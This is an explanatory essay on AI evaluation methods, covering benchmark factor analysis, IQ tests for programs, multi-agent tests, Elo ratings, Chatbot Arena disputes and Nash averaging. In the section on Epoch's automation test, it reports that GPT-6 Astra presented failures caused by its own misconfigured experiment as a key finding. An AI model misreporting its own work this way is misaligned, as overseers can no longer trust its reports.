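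Changing a model and retesting it gives better evidence about whether scores on different tests share a common cause than comparing many models once. If developers train a model on one narrow skill and its scores improve only on tests that use that skill, the skill is at least partly separate from what the other tests measure. If the same training improves scores on every test roughly in proportion to the test's loading on the common factor, a common cause becomes more plausible.

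### How the choice of models and benchmarks affects the factors

Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of an effect of its size and a part specific to that test. The specific parts are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. In a mixed group of small and large models, the effect of size might have a variance of 4, so the correlation between the tests is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Among models of similar size, the effect might have a variance of only 0.25, so the correlation falls to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The general factor therefore seems strong in the mixed group and weak among models of similar size, even though the tests are the same.

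Larger models will probably do better on both reasoning and emotional intelligence, so the two scores may be strongly correlated even if the underlying abilities are separate. This is a serious problem for Freiesleben's discriminant analysis. Comparing models of similar size would be a fairer test.

The choice of benchmarks similarly affects what a factor represents. If eight of ten benchmarks test mathematics, the factor that explains most of the variation in scores will largely reflect performance in mathematics, whatever the researcher calls it.

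In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied factor analysis to more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard used six benchmarks, covering instruction-following, hard mathematics, broad knowledge, expert science questions, mixed reasoning problems and "soft" reasoning. The researchers repeatedly sampled items from all six benchmarks and compared six possible structures.

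The table gives two measures of how well each structure did. Misfit is how far the structure is from reproducing the correlations between items, so lower is better. Prediction is the chance that the structure gives a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one, measured on answers held back from the fitting. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
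| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six benchmark factors that depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus six correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure, in the last row, reproduced the correlations best but predicted new answers poorly, a sign that it had fitted chance patterns. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor model in the fifth row, in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The structure with six unrelated factors predicted answers equally well, so the evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks, not from better predictions within them.

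The researchers also assigned the items to benchmarks at random, and flexible structures could still fit well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a factor named after a benchmark represents a distinct ability. None of the six structures fully accounted for how strongly items from different benchmarks were related, perhaps because the tests share quirks of format or scoring.

The general factor rose strongly and consistently with the number of parameters in a model. The factor specific to broad knowledge also rose, though less consistently, while the factors for expert science questions and mixed reasoning problems barely changed. Hardy and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns from size for complex reasoning. Those last two factors alone give little support for that conclusion, because each contains only what remains after the analysis has removed the general factor. If reasoning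 is a large part of the general factor, then it did improve with size, and the lack of change in the two specific factors is weak evidence against that.

The results for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, were more varied. Models that used a chat template, a sign of such training, were 1.82 units higher on the instruction-following factor but 0.22 lower on the general factor. They were also 1.03 lower on the soft-reasoning factor, though that estimate was much less stable. A single cause that raised or lowered every score together couldn't produce this pattern. But different people built these models, so something other than the training may have caused the differences.

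Hardy and colleagues call the general factor real and stable, and it persisted when they changed the sample of items. However, those items all came from the same six benchmarks, and Thomson's overlapping elements would also produce a stable factor. The 4,000 entries also aren't independent, because many are adapted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. One successful family can appear hundreds of times. Later parts of the study adjust for who submitted each model, which explained 8.6 per cent of the variation in scores, about twice as much as the model's architecture. The comparison of the six structures doesn't include this adjustment.

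Ranking models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average preserved the broad order, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90 per cent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1 per cent did. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the highest positions on the leaderboard are very sensitive to noise. The top of the ranking does depend on the scoring method, but to show that the general factor gives the better ranking, they would need to compare both with an outside measure, such as success at real work.

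None of this analysis is possible with total scores alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish every answer, and introduces an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. But some datasets in the archive have results from only 11 models, far too few to work out how hundreds of items are related.

### Human tests and machines

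Psychologists have studied how test items relate to abilities for a century, but nearly all their evidence comes from people. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, showed how badly that evidence can transfer to computer programs. They wrote a program of about 960 lines that identified the type of question from keywords and then applied a stored rule. For "What is the next number in the sequence?", it checked whether the numbers fitted a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed amount.

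The program averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. It did best on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern recognition, and worst on those that relied on language and general knowledge.

The average also depends on the choice of tests. Eight of the twelve came from one author, Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged 105.5 on those. If those eight counted as a single test, the overall average would fall to about 83.

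Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions by hand, and when they couldn't present a question to the program, they gave it the score expected from guessing. They describe methods for nine common types of question, but had not yet implemented seven of them. This makes the result less impressive as engineering but strengthens the case against using the tests on machines, because a few rules and some guessing were enough for a score that would suggest average intelligence in a person.

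In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged computers to take a specially designed set of IQ tests. He proposed two levels, one where programmers could see the types of question beforehand and a harder one where they couldn't. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that Sanghi and Dowe had already taken up such a challenge with their 2003 program. That program reached only the first level.

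Hiding the question types would stop programmers from writing a rule for each one, but it wouldn't show that the questions measure the same ability in machines as in people. Reaction times, for example, correlate with intelligence in humans, but Hernández-Orallo sees no reason to expect the same in computers. People who continue number sequences well are usually good at other kinds of reasoning too, but Sanghi and Dowe's program wasn't, so its score didn't support the predictions we would make about a person with the same score.

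Researchers who compare animal species have a similar problem. They often adapt a task to each animal's body and senses, for example by having it pull a string to reach food. Meertens and colleagues recommend doing the same for artificial systems, but acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether adapted tasks measure the same ability in every species.

Hernández-Orallo and others tried to avoid human-centred tests by generating environments from computational principles. They gave the same test, through different interfaces, to people and to Q-learning, a simple method that uses rewards to learn which action works best in each situation. The results made sense for people and for Q-learning separately, but when placed on one scale they did not show the real difference between the two.

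Hernández-Orallo suggests the test was too limited. Its patterns were simple, it had no noise or social behaviour, and it didn't adapt to the test-taker. It also gave people no chance to use many of their abilities, such as applying what they had learned elsewhere. Giving two very different kinds of test-taker identical items is therefore not enough to put them on a common scale.

### Measuring abilities through task demands

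Researchers can use factor analysis to look for abilities that might explain a set of scores. They can also start with the items and work out what each one requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for rating the demands of an item, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge it needs. They used a language model to apply the rubrics to items from 63 tasks, and compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models.

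A system's ability on one of these scales is roughly the level of demand at which its success rate falls to half, and its abilities across the scales form a profile. The levels come from written descriptions, so they don't change when stronger models are released.

Suppose half the items in a benchmark need level 4 reasoning and level 1 knowledge, and the other half need level 1 reasoning and level 4 knowledge. System G has a reasoning ability of 5 and a knowledge ability of 2, while System H has the reverse. Both get about half the items right. We would correctly predict from their ability profiles that H will do better on a new task that demands mostly knowledge, whereas their benchmark averages would lead us to expect a tie.

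Zhou and colleagues tested their approach by predicting whether a model would get individual items right, including items from tasks and benchmarks held out of the training data. Predictions based on the demand ratings were better than those from two methods that used the item's text directly, and the advantage was greatest on the held-out tasks. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing scores, because a profile that only described the old benchmarks would have failed on new ones.

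It doesn't show that a model contains 18 separate abilities. If the items that demand a lot of reasoning also tend to demand a lot of knowledge, the data can't separate the two. The ratings also depend on a language model correctly identifying what an item requires, which is most doubtful for the hardest items. Even benchmarks that are new to the predictor usually have short questions and answers that are easy to check, while office work may involve demands that none of the rubrics describe.

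### Epoch's test of models on its own work

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The two models have different strengths. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable's 167.

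In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested both models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders used the same criteria they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Both models averaged 65 per cent. For this pair, the index was a fair guide to how they compared at Epoch's work.

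The index was much less useful for judging whether either model could do the work. The same was true of the newer versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which were among the six models that fell short of Epoch's employee standard in Hong's test. The index ranks models against each other, and even the best of them can fall short of what an employer needs.

One pair of models with similar scores is also too little evidence that the index generally predicts performance at work. The 65 per cent averages covered just five categories of work, so a large difference in one category could change them considerably, and models with equal averages can have different strengths. Epoch would need results from many more models to find out how well the index usually predicts performance at work.

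The choice of tasks may also have affected the scores. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. That makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it lowers the models' average, as the filter on Humanity's Last Exam does.

A score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that a model completed 65 per cent of the work, either. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected the work on every one of those tasks or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other language models but set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Astra could write the code and run the experiment, but it didn't recognise that its own setup had caused the failures, and without that ability the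 rest of its work was of little use.

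## When other agents are part of the task

The sum 417 + 386 is the same item for every system that attempts it, but a game of chess depends on the opponent, who makes half the moves. Chess against a beginner and chess against a grandmaster have the same board, rules and scoring, but they are different items, so a 90 per cent win rate means little unless we know who the opponents were.

Hernández-Orallo deals with this by enlarging the task space. Each member of M becomes a game combined with a line-up, the particular set of other agents present. Its weight is the weight of the game times the weight of the line-up given that game:

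Φ(π) = Σ p(g) · p(l | g) · E[R(π, g, l)], with the sum running over every game g and line-up l.

If chess has half the weight in an evaluation, and a fifth of the chess games are against a grandmaster, then chess against a grandmaster has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An evaluator who says only that chess and poker count equally has not specified what share of each game's matches is played against each opponent.

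*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) adds a weight for the role an agent plays, since playing the hunter is a different task from playing the hunted. It also keeps the weight of each line-up of agents the same across games. This makes the formulas simpler and suits opponents that can play any game. But strong poker players aren't usually strong chess players, so a realistic pool of opponents will often differ from game to game.

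### How quickly the combinations multiply

In a two-player game with 20 agents, each agent has 19 possible opponents. In a four-player game, it can meet 19 × 18 × 17 / 6 = 969 different sets of three others, so ten such games give 9,690 combinations of game and opponents. If seating matters, the agent can take any of four seats and the others can fill the rest in six orders, which raises the total to 232,560. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also let the same agent fill several seats, which raises it to 320,000.

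The task space also grows when somebody joins. A 21st agent adds 171 line-ups to each four-player game, although nobody has changed the games.

No evaluator will play all of these line-ups, so evaluators have to sample them, just as they sample items. Repeated matches against one opponent provide little evidence of performance against the other 18.

### One player, three populations

If a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, a player who always chooses rock averages (0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.50 against opponents who play rock, paper and scissors equally often. Against a population that plays 10 per cent rock, 10 per cent paper and 80 per cent scissors, the same player averages 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.80 × 1 = 0.85.

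| Player | Even mix | 80% scissors, 10% each of the others | 80% paper, 10% each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Always paper | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Always scissors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Rock goes from first place to last when the population switches from scissors to paper. The even mix can't separate these players, even though it looks like the fairest pool. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out the same problem in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Every agent gets the same average result against an opponent who plays at random, however intelligent the agent is.

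### Elo ratings

A plain win rate treats a win over a beginner and a win over a champion alike. Elo ratings, which come from chess, correct for this. If player A's rating is d points above player B's, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, 200 points gives 0.76 and 400 points gives 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a constant of 20, beating an equal opponent earns 10 points, and beating someone rated 400 points lower earns about two.

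The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve but fits all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter. The curve is also the one-parameter curve of item response theory, with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty, so the model also assumes that a single scale is enough. On that scale, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. This property, called transitivity, lets the model compare two players who have never met.

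An Elo model gives each player one rating, so it cannot represent the results among three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. If each pair plays equally often, all three get the same rating, and the model predicts an even contest in matches whose results are certain. Changing only how often each pair plays changes the ratings. If rock meets scissors 80 times and the other two pairs meet 10 times each, the best-fitting ratings put rock 196 points above paper, and the model predicts that rock will score an average of 0.76 per game against paper, although rock always loses to it.

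When one scale does fit, pairing some players more often than others changes how precise the ratings are but doesn't favour anyone. So it is worth checking how well the scale fits before trusting a rating. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo propose measuring the fit by the share of groups of three agents whose results against one another fit a strict order. That share is zero for the three players above.

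Ratings also require a connected pool of players. A rating of 1,500 in one league can't be compared with a rating of 1,500 in another if no member of one has played a member of the other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1957 result that matches between two groups aren't enough if one group wins them all, because the fitted gap between the groups then has no finite value.

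### Choosing the opponents

Hernández-Orallo recommends that organisers of yearly competitions keep past entrants in the pool, because the shared players let them measure progress from one year to the next. But old systems tend to be weak, and as they accumulate, developers can gain more by learning to beat them than by preparing for strong opponents.

A standard opponent makes results easier to compare, but developers can tune their systems to it. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of Chinook, a program that plays English draughts perfectly. A perfect opponent creates another problem. Draughts is a draw when neither side makes a mistake, so the best possible result against Chinook is a draw, and a match against it can't show which of two very good programs is better.

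A program can generate opponents as well as items. Random programs usually play badly, so Hernández-Orallo suggests giving generated opponents an advantage, such as better sensors or extra information about the match. In one experiment he describes, 2,000 generated agents each faced 50 different teams. When only the best eight agents took part, average rewards fell but the range of results widened. Stronger opponents can therefore separate agents better, but the researchers had to run 100,000 trials to find the best eight.

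Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that choosing opponents of the right standard is circular, because the evaluator has to know how good they are, which is what the test is supposed to find out. One way to avoid this is to start with any pool of opponents and keep giving more weight to the agents that do well. The opponents then get stronger over time, so the score of an agent that never changes will probably fall.

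Whichever pool the organisers choose, entering ten copies of the scissors player would raise rock's average. Nash averaging is meant to solve this problem by deriving each opponent's weight in the average from the results.

### Melting Pot: opponents held out of training

An agent can also learn to work well with its training partners but fail with other agents. The DeepMind paper *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for this. Each scenario combines a substrate, meaning the map, objects and rules of a game, with a background population of other agents. Developers may train their agents on the substrate without limit, but the agents must not meet the background population before the test. The agents under test can't train during a scenario, and their score is their average reward, excluding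 the background agents' rewards.

A berry-growing game in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the population matters. Sixteen players share a field where berries of a colour ripen faster the more plants have that colour. Everyone gains if the players settle on one colour, but each player gets two points for a berry of its favourite colour and one for any other. In one scenario, four visitors who prefer red join 12 agents who plant green, and the visitors do best to go along with green. In another, the 12 agents plant red, so the visitors don't have to give way, even though the game and their preferences are the same.

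The agents under test are a minority in some scenarios, as here, and a majority in others. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or common on the roads. The 2021 version also has scenarios in which every player is a copy of the same agent.

The designers trained the opponents by reinforcement learning, rewarding each for a particular kind of behaviour, because building hundreds by hand would have been slow. One agent, for example, cleans a polluted river only when others are cleaning it. Training opponents this way made it practical to expand the suite from 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios in 2021 to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios a year later.

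Agents often scored well with their training partners and badly with strangers. In a stag hunt, players get the most by hunting together, but a hunter whose partner backs out gets little. Agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well in training as those trained to maximise their own, but much worse in the test, because they had learned only to cooperate and the background agents exploited them. In the polluted river game, however, where berries grow only if somebody cleans the river, the agents trained for group reward were the only ones to do significantly better than chance. The choice between the two kinds of training therefore depends on how much weight each game gets.

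In a game about running chemical reactions, one type of agent did well in training and in the other scenarios but poorly when all the players were copies of the same agent. Some of these agents had learned one specialised job and relied on others to do the rest.

Melting Pot puts rewards on a common scale by giving 0 to the worst agent in a scenario and 1 to the best. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually one trained on that scenario. This scale sometimes gives misleading scores. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent did so badly that every other agent got a high score, although Agapiou and colleagues found that none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent came first because it stayed out of the way of the competent cooks.

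The ranking of training methods changed between versions. In 2021, V-MPO came first of three and A3C last, but in 2022 a version of A3C under a new name came first. The opponents were also new, but Agapiou and colleagues attribute the change mainly to PopArt, a component that rescales rewards during training. V-MPO already had it in 2021, and A3C had gained it by 2022. The researchers offer several explanations for the fall of the third method, OPRE, including harder new scenarios. So we can't tell from the two versions how much a new pool of opponents can reorder a ranking.

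Melting Pot is open source, so its opponents stay unfamiliar only if developers follow the rule against training on them. The first version had no games involving language, which Leibo and colleagues call its largest omission, so a high score would be weak evidence about how an AI agent negotiates a contract.

### Checking that the other agents matter

An environment can contain several agents without being a social test. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate mazes, each rewarded with the average of their two results. Their rewards always match, but neither agent can affect what the other does.

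They therefore propose measuring the interaction directly. Action dependency measures how much an agent's actions change when the other agents change, and reward dependency measures how much its rewards change. A player who always chooses rock has an action dependency of zero because it plays the same way against everyone. Its reward dependency is 1, the maximum, because it gets a different result against each of rock, paper and scissors. A player who studied its opponent's earlier choices would have a high action dependency and could beat all three fixed players nearly every time.

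Two other properties describe how well a test tells agents apart. Fine discrimination compares two agents' results in each line-up, while coarse discrimination compares only their overall scores. Against an even mix of rock, paper and scissors players, "always rock" and "always paper" get different results from every opponent but the same average. If we measure discrimination as the fraction of comparisons that differ, fine discrimination is 1 and coarse discrimination is 0.

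Other properties describe whether the agents' interests conflict, whether an agent gains from anticipating what others will do, and practical matters such as whether every seat is equivalent. If the seats are equivalent, an evaluator only needs to test an agent in one of them.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo applied the properties to matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma, a predator-and-prey chase, Pac-Man and RoboCup robot football. In all five, both kinds of dependency can fall to zero if the evaluator fills the pool of opponents with agents that behave identically. A well-chosen pool can raise reward dependency to the maximum in the prisoner's dilemma, but even the best pool doesn't guarantee any reward dependency in matching pennies or robot football.

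They judged none of the five a valid test of social intelligence. Robot football also depends on other skills, such as understanding motion, while matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma have no teammates to cooperate with. In the chase and in Pac-Man, the hunters win easily once they reach a certain level, so the game no longer distinguishes between good players. These judgements apply to small, old testbeds, and the properties leave out communication between teammates, which a test of today's language models would need to include. But once the matches have been played, measuring how much an agent's behaviour and rewards change with the line-up takes little extra work, and it would be a sensible check on any multi-agent benchmark.

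### Language models in arenas

Language models now compete with one another too, in game arenas such as the one Google's Kaggle platform opened in 2025 with chess. The organisers choose the games, and the entrants form the pool of opponents. A chess rating from matches among language models ranks those models, but it can't be compared with a human player's rating until some of the models have played people, or programs that have played people. Hernández-Orallo describes an older competition, General Game Playing, whose entrants learn the rules of each game only when it starts. This makes it hard to specialise in one game, but a player's result still depends on who else enters.

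In Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, members of the public type prompts, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Neither model sees the other's answer, much like the two agents in separate mazes, so the arena doesn't test social ability. The opponent is still part of the item, because a good answer can lose to a better one. The users' prompts therefore set the first factor of p, and the operators' rule for pairing models sets the second. The site first used Elo ratings and later switched to the Bradley–Terry model.

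Singh and colleagues examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. They found that the mix of prompts had shifted a great deal. Russian prompts rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4 per cent in March 2024, when the site added a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen to 6.2 per cent by January 2025. Such shifts can raise or lower a model's rating even if the model stays the same.

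A model that has left the arena can't benefit from new kinds of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two types of task, and gradually shifted the contests from the first type to the second. Model D usually lost to model B on the first type and beat it on the second. When D left halfway through, the final order of all four models changed. The real arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement distorted the real arena's ranking.

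The site also paired models unevenly. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is reasonable for a product, but for measurement Singh and colleagues prefer a rule that the operators themselves once proposed, which favours pairs whose ranking is still uncertain.

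Part of the dispute is about which models count as open. Arena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8 per cent of the leaderboard, and put the figure at 40.9 per cent. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent of the data, and that less open models with downloadable weights received another 29.7 per cent. The two shares add up to 38.6 per cent, which is close to Arena's figure.

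The most serious criticism concerns private testing. Companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They simulated how much this could raise a model's score, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

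Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly called this difference ordinary statistical noise, since the margins of error were about 20 points either way, but a company that can keep its best score benefits from that noise. If those margins are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. If that copy then received an equal number of new votes, the advantage would halve.

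One version can score higher than another because it is better, as well as by luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may be real. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, but "best" here means best on the prompts its users send. Those prompts can't exceed 12,000 characters, and they cover some topics more than others. One sample of 33,000 contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

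Companies can also train on the prompts they receive. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 arena prompts with a language model as judge. The version trained with no arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons against a fixed reference model, and the version trained with 70 per cent arena data won 49.9 per cent. The MMLU score went from 66.5 to 65.9, so the training improved performance on one task distribution but not in general. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but prompts in the arena also repeat, and 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

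Arena said it would mark retired models clearly. If more than 10 versions had been in testing at once, it would also label the released model's score provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would reduce the effect of luck on the score, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's users like best. That advantage is a real improvement for anyone whose prompts resemble theirs.

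## Reweighting environments when agents are compared

The people who type prompts into Chatbot Arena determine how much each kind of prompt counts. In most suites of environments, the weights depend on what the designers happened to add. Suites tend to grow, and some of the new environments test much the same thing as the old ones. If every environment counts equally, agents that are good at the duplicated tasks move up the ranking. Most of the environments in this section are video games, but the arithmetic is the same for exam questions.

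*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three agents and three tasks. Someone then adds a fourth task, a minor variant of the third.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Variant of task 3 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

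A drops from first to last and C rises from last to first, although the agents haven't changed and the suite tests almost nothing new.

Copies of agents distort ratings too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent, and A beats C 90 per cent. If the pool contains ten copies of B, the Elo ratings imply that A should beat C only 63 per cent of the time, because the close games against B have the most influence on the fit.

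A rating method is clone-invariant if adding copies of a task or an agent leaves the other ratings unchanged. Plain averages and Elo ratings don't have this property.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a method for reweighting environments. It starts from a table of scores on a common scale, with a row for each agent and a column for each environment, and treats the table as a game. One player picks an agent and the other picks an environment. The first player wins the agent's score in that environment, and the second player loses the same amount. Either player can choose at random, with any probabilities.

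The method then finds a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. If there are several, it uses the one with the most evenly spread probabilities. The second player's probabilities become the weights on the environments, and each agent's weighted average is its Nash average.

In the three-task example, a second player who always picked task 1 would face agent A and lose 89 points, and one who always picked task 3 would face C and lose 99. The best strategy is to pick task 1 about 70 per cent of the time and task 3 about 30 per cent. A and C then average 85.06 each, and B averages 85. Adding the variant of task 3 doesn't change this, because the second player would lose slightly more by using it and so gives it zero weight. An exact copy of task 3 would share the 30 per cent with the original.

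When agents play one another, both players in the game choose agents. The payoff is the logarithm of the odds that one agent beats the other, which is zero for an even match. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 99 per cent of the time. In each pairing, the log-odds are 4.6 for the favourite and −4.6 for the other agent, so every agent's plain average is zero.

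If a second copy of C is added, A's plain average becomes (0 + 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6) / 4 = −1.15, B's becomes 1.15, and both copies of C stay at zero. B appears to be the best agent only because it beats C, which is now counted twice. At the Nash equilibrium, A and B each have a weight of one third and each copy of C has one sixth. A's Nash average is therefore 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0, and the others are zero too. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding exact copies never changes the Nash averages.

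### Atari, with a human in the table

They then applied the method to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, a standard test of reinforcement learning. They rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. Some agents appeared more than once because the results came from several papers, so the data already contained the kind of redundancy the method was meant to handle.

The human baseline ranked eighth by plain average, with 0.470 against 0.755 for the best agent. It tied for first with four other agents by Nash average, at 0.354. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the suite had too many games that suited the learning agents of the time, and that AI had not yet surpassed human performance on Atari.

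The tie is weaker evidence for this than it looks. At equilibrium, every agent the first player uses must have the same average, or the player would switch to the better ones. A tie at the top is therefore normal for this method and doesn't mean the five agents were equally good. It does suggest that the human could do something the other agents couldn't, and that the plain average gave this ability little weight. The conclusion about AI is also out of date, since in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual set.

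### Objections to Nash averaging

That analysis gave all the weight to five of the 54 games: Double Dunk (32 per cent), Centipede (29), Private Eye (21.5), Asterix (13) and Montezuma's Revenge (about 5). The second player chooses environments where even the best agents score poorly, so the result is closer to a worst-case score than to an average. Most of the data has no effect on it.

Lanctot and colleagues found the same pattern with language models. AgentBench tests models in eight environments, and GPT-4 came first in seven of them. Under Nash averaging, GPT-4 only tied with the much weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, because the method put 86.5 per cent of the weight on web shopping and the rest on household tasks, a weighting that few people choosing between the two models would have wanted.

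The weights also depend on which agents take part. With eight Atari agents, Lanctot and colleagues found that all the weight fell on Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. When they added a human and an agent that played at random, three of those four games lost all their weight, and Asterix, Gopher and Montezuma's Revenge replaced them. A clone-invariant method protects against copies, but a new agent that isn't a copy can still change which games receive weight.

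Small changes in results can cause large changes in ratings. Suppose A beats B about 82 per cent of the time, B beats C equally often, and C beats A 50.5 per cent of the time. This is a cycle, so all three have a Nash average of zero. If A improves slightly and beats C 50.5 per cent of the time, the cycle disappears and all the weight moves to A. C's Nash average barely changes, but B's drops to about −1.5. Telling these two cases apart would take tens of thousands of games between A and C, so in practice B's rating could depend on luck.

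Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, including that the method takes control of the weights away from the user.

### When repetition should count

Losing that control matters most when repetition reflects real use. If half of a company's requests resemble task 3 in the first example, the four-task average is roughly right and C deserves to come first. Copying a task in an equal-weight average gives it more weight, so, as Lanctot and colleagues point out, a method that ignores copies gives evaluators no way to express that one task is more important than another.

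An evaluator can first decide how much each kind of work should count, based on its frequency or economic value, and then divide that weight among the environments that test it. Adding another environment for the same kind of work then makes the estimate for that kind more precise without giving it more weight. The evaluator also has to decide which environments test the same kind of work, which is often hard.

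The same applies to agents. Ten copies of one player in a tournament just reflect who happened to enter, but ten thousand identical self-driving cars in a city are part of the conditions another car has to handle.

### Voting

Lanctot and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and they look for voting rules that are unaffected by copies of agents. A copied task still counts as another vote, so the evaluator keeps control of the weights. Because the votes are rankings, the tasks' scores don't need a common scale. Nash averaging does need one, since on raw Atari scores it would put all its weight on Skiing, where every agent's score is a large negative number.

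Many rules are not safe against copies. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) examine a rule that HELM, a large suite of language model tests, uses to rank models by the share of comparisons they win. Their example has nine tasks and three models, here called X, Y and Z. Four tasks rank the models X, Y, Z; three rank them Y, Z, X; and two rank them Z, X, Y. X and Y tie with 10 wins each, and Z has 7.

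Then a fourth model joins and finishes directly behind Y on every task. Y beats the newcomer on all nine tasks, while X beats it only on the six where X also beats Y. Y now has 19 wins and X has 16 (the paper prints 17), so Y moves ahead. Under this rule, a developer could improve a model's rank by entering a slightly worse copy of it.

The ranked pairs rule prevents this. It compares two models at a time, accepts the results in order, starting with the largest margin, and skips any result that contradicts those already accepted. Y beats Z by 7 tasks to 2, and X beats Y by 6 to 3. Z beats X by 5 to 4, but accepting that result would complete a cycle, so the rule skips it. The final order is X, Y, Z, with the new model, Z, in last place.

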